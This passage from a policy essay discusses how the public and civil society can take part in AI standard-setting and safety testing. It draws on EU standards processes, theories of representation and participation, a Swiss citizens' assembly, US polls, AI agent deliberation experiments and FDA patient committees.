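| Publish standards experts' employers and consultants' clients | Outsiders could see when several countries' experts work for one company | The company could still send them |
| Send everyone the minutes of company workshops within a week | Other groups could answer the companies' arguments | They would need staff to read the minutes and reply |
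| Hold civil society workshops before each draft | Groups could speak while the text was still open | Companies could prepare more thoroughly |
| Give the four accredited organisations votes on standards | National delegations couldn't simply outvote them without noticing | Four votes would rarely decide anything |

The first two changes would help small groups most because they reduce the work. A rights group that can read reliable minutes doesn't have to attend every meeting. Other kinds of openness create more work. Camille Dornier, who followed JTC 21 for the European consumer organisation BEUC, said that even if the accredited groups could join the international committees automatically, they would have to double their resources to do so.

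A bigger change would be to take the most contested standards away from the private bodies. The University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn* reports that the researchers Yeung and Shaw want the Commission to write "common specifications" instead when a digital standard causes serious political disagreement. The Commission would then have to consult the Advisory Forum. But in its reply to the Ombudsman, which the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026) dates to 12 February, the Commission said it had no plans to write common specifications for the AI Act. Companies could also lobby the Commission directly, as they did over the code.

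Rules can't do much about the difference in staff and money. One person at a nonprofit told the observatory that big technology companies have more people on their policy teams than all the civil society organisations combined. More funding could close some of that gap, and the EU's grants to ETUC and ANEC show that governments can pay for groups to participate without choosing what they say. A similar fund could pay for specialists shared by several small organisations, and for legal help when a company subpoenas one of them. The fund would need to last for years, because specialists who leave when a one-year grant runs out take their knowledge with them, while the companies' experts have spent decades building up theirs.

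## Who can claim to represent the public?

More money would let public interest groups attend more meetings, but it wouldn't show that they speak for the public. Groups such as the Midas Project are not elected. Advocacy groups also depend on donors and disagree about basic questions. The organisations that called for a moratorium on frontier AI and the evaluators who want to be based inside AI companies can't both speak for everyone.

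Elected governments can reply that they already represent the public, and that voters can remove them. This is a good objection to giving any group a veto, but governments learn very little from elections about how to test AI, because voters choose between whole programmes and AI is a small part of them. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports a September 2026 poll in which 1,502 registered US voters put AI last among 13 issues they cared about. The same poll, commissioned for a new organisation launched by the former congressional candidate Alex Bores, found that voters of both parties wanted the public to decide AI's future. An AP-NORC poll in October found that Americans had little confidence in either party to manage AI, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026).

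### Three claims to represent people

The political theorist Hanna Pitkin separated several meanings of representation in *The Concept of Representation* (1967). Three of them help here:

- **Authorisation.** People have given someone the right to speak for them, usually by voting. A related test is whether they can remove that person later.
- **Resemblance.** The representative is like the people represented, for instance in age, income or experience of disability.
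- **Acting in their interest.** The representative does what is good for people and responds to their wishes, or explains why not.

Suppose a regulator wants one public member on a panel that reviews tests of AI systems' cyber capabilities. A union official would have a mandate, but only from the union's members. A randomly chosen shopkeeper would be more typical of the public, but might accept whatever the engineers say. A lawyer from a rights group might be the best at defending people's interests, but could misjudge what those interests are, and the public couldn't vote the lawyer out.

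Advocacy groups mostly claim to act in people's interest. In a letter signed before the 2025 Paris summit and published in Data Privacy Brasil's *Global AI governance*, more than 40 organisations described civil society as a whistleblower, a source of expertise and a challenger to those who defend their own interests. Groups can do all of this without being elected. PauseAI, for example, needed no mandate to point out that Google hadn't published a model card, because anyone could check. A group that wants to vote on whether a company may release a model needs a much better claim to represent the public, since its vote would bind people who never chose it.

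### Consultation and shared power

In *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969), Sherry Arnstein, who had worked on US urban programmes, ranked public participation on eight rungs by how much power participants have. On the bottom two, manipulation and therapy, officials try to win people over or change their attitudes. The next three are informing, consultation and placation, which Arnstein called tokenism because officials still make every decision. People share or hold power only on the top three, which are partnership, delegated power and citizen control.

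On Arnstein's ladder of citizen participation, publishing a system card counts as informing, and inviting comments on a draft standard counts as consultation. The EU's Advisory Forum is mostly placation, because its members can advise but the Commission decides. Partnership would require something like a panel whose agreement a developer needed before release.

The Paris letter complained that officials often consult civil society after making their decisions, "in a performative and tick-the-box manner". It asked for permanent seats and a duty to respond to contributions.

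The ladder measures power and leaves out whom the participants represent. Ten hand-picked activists with a veto would stand near the top and might speak for almost nobody. Pitkin's distinctions fill that gap, and the two frameworks together make it easier to compare the main ways of bringing in the public:

| Method | Claim to represent | How it can go wrong | Evaluation decisions it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
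| Reserved seats for organisations | Acting in people's interest; some authorisation if members elect their leaders | Officials choose agreeable groups, or donors influence them | Disclosure rules, evaluators' independence, checking promises |
| Members of affected communities | Resemblance through experience | One person has to speak for thousands, or organisers collect stories and ignore them | Choosing harms to test, writing and grading tasks |
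| Citizens chosen by lot | Resemblance to the whole population | Organisers choose the question and the experts, and officials ignore the answer | Acceptable risk, reviews of past decisions |
| Opinion surveys | Resemblance, with more people but less thought | Sponsors choose the wording | Whether to require tests, and who should run them |

### Organisations and affected communities

An organisation with a reserved seat can compare this year's safety framework with the one from two years ago, which a newcomer would struggle to do. But the organisations best able to fill a seat may not be close to the people they speak for. *Pathways to Inclusion* (Gálvez Callirgos, 2025) surveyed 85 civil society organisations, mostly in Africa, Latin America and Asia. Nearly half had more than 50 staff, and the sample included universities and professional associations. Forty-two took part in AI governance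 through academic partnerships, compared with 16 through government consultations.

Gálvez Callirgos recommends reserved seats, open calls with clear criteria, and published reports on how officials used the advice. If the groups elected their own representative, that person would have the groups' authorisation but not the public's.

People with direct experience of a harm can help most while testers are still designing a test. *VERA-MH* (2026) describes an evaluation of how AI systems handle users at risk of suicide. Its designers invited comments for 60 days from clinicians, developers, advocacy groups and people with lived experience. They regarded the choice of what to measure as "fundamentally an issue of power". By Arnstein's standard this was consultation, because the designers decided which comments to accept. However, the test is open source, so anyone can also propose changes to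 it.

According to *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* (2026), what people say in a workshop often ends up in a written report rather than a test that developers can rerun on later models. The paper proposes a ledger that links each concern to a repeatable test. For example, a tenant might suspect that an AI assistant recommends different neighborhoods to people with different surnames. Testers could write 200 pairs of questions that differ only in the surname and run them on every new version. The tenant wouldn't have to attend another workshop, and outsiders could see whether the developer had run the test.

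### Forty Swiss residents chosen by lot

In November 2025, 40 residents of French-speaking Switzerland spent two weekends deliberating about AI. The organisers were the AI Center at EPFL, a federal technology institute in Lausanne, and researchers at the University of Geneva. EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) explains how they chose the members:

1. The Federal Statistical Office supplied 7,000 random addresses.
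2. Of the people who received a letter, 734 answered a questionnaire.
3. Of those, 177 said they were willing and able to attend for four days.
4. A weighted lottery picked 40, balancing age, sex, education and politics as far as possible.

The lottery drew only from the people willing to take part, about 2.5% of those invited. These volunteers were more educated than the other respondents and less likely to be on the right. Weighting partly corrected this, reducing the share with a university-level education from 49% of volunteers to 37.5% of the final group. It couldn't correct for unmeasured differences, such as greater confidence in public speaking.

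On the first weekend, members heard from experts and two national politicians, and sorted their concerns into eight clusters. On the second, they narrowed these to five issues and wrote 20 proposals, settling some choices by vote. One proposal was for legislation and an independent audit body to check compliance with ethical and good-practice criteria. Others included a federal AI office and a levy on providers that cause lasting job losses. The members concluded that companies shouldn't be the only ones checking their own conduct, but they didn't discuss how many attempts a model should get at a task.

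The organisers had some influence over what members heard. An EPFL professor gave the introductory talk on AI, and one of the proposals is for lasting research funding, with EPFL as an example recipient. Members also became more favourable to AI on average. These facts don't show bias, since people who learn about AI may reasonably come to like it more. Members rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11, though they had no rival event to compare it with. An assembly on safety testing should let critics of the industry choose some of the speakers.

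The assembly had no power over any decision. The organisers call its proposals "a working basis" for later debate, and no authority had promised to adopt or answer them. Ireland's assembly on abortion had much more influence because politicians took up its work and held a referendum in 2018. An Irish parliamentary committee has twice recommended an assembly on AI and digital technology. SCL's *Irish Joint Committee on Artificial Intelligence publishes First Interim Report* covers the report that first recommended it, and Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens’ Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says the committee did so again in June 2026. In Britain, the University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* describes a proposal for a permanent one.

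*What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* argues that citizens' assemblies can set acceptable levels of risk and later judge whether institutions acted legitimately. They shouldn't diagnose a technical incident, which requires speed, expertise and sometimes confidential information, but they could decide in advance what officials may do in an emergency.

### What polls found about independent testing

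Polls can include far more people than an assembly. Pollsters asked about testing in different ways in three American polls from May and June 2026. The polling company Verasight sponsored its own survey, reported in *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026). The campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) polled Republican voters. The AI Policy Institute published the third poll in *AI Toplines* (2026).

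| Poll | Sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verasight | 1,690 US adults | Support or oppose requiring independent, third-party review of the most powerful systems before deployment | 89% support, 11% oppose |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation | About 750 Republican voters | Choose between voluntary company tests, no requirement, and "Independent security testing should be required by law for the most advanced AI systems" | 71% chose the legal requirement, 17% voluntary tests |
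| AI Policy Institute | 1,007 likely voters | Support or oppose formal safety review of advanced models, after an argument for each side | 65% support, 19% oppose, 15% not sure |
| AI Policy Institute | The same voters | Choose between required and voluntary government review before release | 65% required, 22% voluntary, 14% not sure |

Support for testing fell from 89% to 65% when people heard an objection about red tape and could say they weren't sure. Part of that gap may be because the lower figure is for government review and comes from likely voters. But a large majority favoured testing under every wording. Similarly, in a 2025 survey of 1,202 adults by the Program for Public Consultation at the University of Maryland, majorities were receptive to the argument that regulation may harm innovation but still backed five proposals to regulate AI.

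A later Quinnipiac University poll of 1,202 adults in late September found that a vast majority wanted companies to meet independent safety benchmarks even if this slowed development, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026). But 69% also thought it important to stay ahead of China, and respondents didn't have to choose between the two goals.

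Polls are much less reliable as a mandate for a particular policy. The AI Policy Institute offered voters a choice between no regulation and a temporary ban on building more powerful AI, and 63% chose the ban. When it offered the same voters a ban or compulsory safeguards, 21% chose the ban and 66% chose the safeguards. A campaigner for a moratorium could accurately quote the first result, and a company could accurately quote the second.

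When Verasight asked people whether they trusted the government or Anthropic more to determine whether a model was safe, 56% said they weren't familiar enough with the situation to have an opinion. Although polls are good evidence that the public wants independent tests, they are very weak evidence of a particular test's quality.

### AI agents as representatives

Google DeepMind researchers have tried letting AI agents deliberate for people, as a cheaper way to include many of them. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026), an agent interviewed each person and then argued for their views while a group divided a budget between AI safety priorities. The 746 participants also tried joining a discussion themselves and giving their views to a single AI that wrote the policy alone. Most preferred to take part themselves, but they preferred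 having an agent to using the single AI. Agents closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the single AI and taking part in person.

Agents could discuss confidential test results that a company wouldn't show to 746 strangers, but the people they represented would have to trust an agent whose work they couldn't check. Influence was also uneven. In 5,947 simulated discussions, agents told to write more or cooperate less got results closer to what their person wanted. Agents based on Claude Opus 5 had the most influence, and those based on Mistral Large had the least. A public process would have to give everyone the same model and similar instructions, or people who knew how to prompt an agent would gain an advantage. Anthis and colleagues recommend using agents to amplify human input, not replace it.

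### Are capability tests purely technical?

An engineer might accept all this for regulation in general but object to public involvement in the tests themselves, because a model's score, such as 12 working attacks out of 40, is a fact that a vote can't change.

Matias and Price (2025), in *How public involvement can improve the science of AI*, argue in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* that involving people with lived experience can make evaluations more accurate. HRDAG's *New Research Shows Community Engagement Improves the Validity and Reliability* (2025), from the human rights research group that Price directs, lists five ways this can happen:

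- **Equipoise:** people who disagree, or don't know what to do, commit to a shared process and accept its outcome.
- **Measurement:** they help testers measure the right thing. Lower healthcare costs, for example, may mean only that sick people have stopped seeing doctors.
- **Explanation:** they help explain why a system produces the results it does.
- **Inference:** they help find and correct bias in the data behind a prediction.
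- **Interpretation:** they help work out what the findings mean.

Their best example concerns complaints against the Chicago police. The department published its own summaries until a judge forced it to release the full text in 2020. Hundreds of volunteers read and categorised complaints, and researchers used their labels to train a model that sorted the rest. HRDAG's *The Data are Clear* (2025) explains that volunteers found allegations of sexual assault that the police had labelled as more routine misconduct, such as an improper search. A model trained on the police labels could have reproduced them perfectly and still been badly wrong about what people had alleged.

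This is good evidence that official categories can hide harm, but weaker evidence about tests for dangerous capabilities. The examples come largely from the two researchers' own work, and the Chicago work had no comparison group of outside experts doing the same job without volunteers. Residents also know a lot about how police treat them, but few know how to grow a virus, and a public workshop on the details could help an attacker.

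Even so, a technical test depends on choices that engineers can't settle by measurement alone. Suppose testers count a simulated attack on a hospital as successful only if the model takes over the whole network. A nurse might point out that patients are in danger once staff can't read medication records, which an attacker could achieve much earlier. A test revised to count that as a success would be just as technical, but it would detect a danger the original missed.

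Testers could learn this by interviewing a few nurses, without giving anyone a seat. Interviews often suffice when testers need facts, but not when they need a judgement about what people should have to tolerate. On OpenAI's TroubleshootingBench, for example, a lower threshold would put safeguards on more models that turn out to be harmless, while a higher one would miss more dangerous models. Experts can estimate how often each mistake would happen, but they have no special authority to decide how many product delays are acceptable to avoid one disaster.

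*Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics* (2026) found both kinds of contribution in a less dangerous field. Community members knew things about cultural objects that reference pictures didn't capture, which made the scoring more valid. They could also choose between several accurate depictions based on how they wanted others to see them, a choice that technical skill couldn't have settled.

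### Patients and consumers on drug committees

Drug regulators have tried to combine expertise with public membership for decades. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks committees of outside experts to review evidence and vote in public, often on whether a drug's benefits outweigh its risks. US law requires the FDA's drug committees to include a representative of consumer interests and one from industry. On these committees the consumer representative normally votes and the industry representative doesn't, while on medical device panels neither votes. The FDA began adding patient representatives in 1991, starting with HIV drugs. In Europe, a 2000 law gave patient organisations three voting seats on the committee for rare disease medicines.

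The FDA trains its patient representatives, gives them briefing documents, covers their travel costs, pays them for their time and screens them for conflicts of interest. By contrast, participants in drafting the EU's code of practice for AI sometimes had to apply to speak before they had seen the document.

The committees only advise the FDA, which departed from their recommendations about 22% of the time between 2008 and 2015, usually to be stricter (Zhang, Schwartz and Ross, 2019). That figure measures the influence of whole committees, and a single consumer vote among a dozen or so rarely changes the majority. Patients can have more influence by other routes. In 2016, patients and families campaigned hard for eteplirsen, a drug for Duchenne muscular dystrophy. A committee voted 7–6 that the evidence did not support accelerated approval, and the FDA approved the drug anyway. People still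 disagree about whether the FDA was being responsive or failed to resist pressure.

Patients seem to have more measurable influence earlier in the process. The European Medicines Agency invites some of them to help advise companies on how to design trials. Murphy and colleagues (2022) found that patients' input changed the advice in about a fifth of the cases they studied. Agency staff helped write the study and had some reason to find the programme useful. But the result is plausible, because patients can say which symptoms matter before a trial starts and can do little about a badly chosen measure once it ends. The equivalent for AI would be to involve people when testers choose which risks and tasks to include, well before a release vote.

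Patient groups also show how industry money can compromise a representative. McCoy and colleagues (2017) examined 104 large US patient organisations and found that at least 83% took money from drug, device or biotechnology companies. If AI regulators reserved seats for civil society groups, they would need to ask those groups about their donors from the start, as they should with evaluators.

AI differs from drugs in who bears the risk. A patient who takes a drug accepts its side effects in the hope of getting better. Someone whose hospital shuts down after an AI-assisted attack may never have used the model. A panel that copied the FDA by appointing a satisfied AI customer would therefore choose the wrong person. A hospital worker or a patient would have a better claim to the seat. The FDA can also refuse to approve a drug, which gives its committees' votes some force. Under the White House's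 voluntary framework, it isn't clear that anyone could refuse to approve a model, whatever a public member advised.
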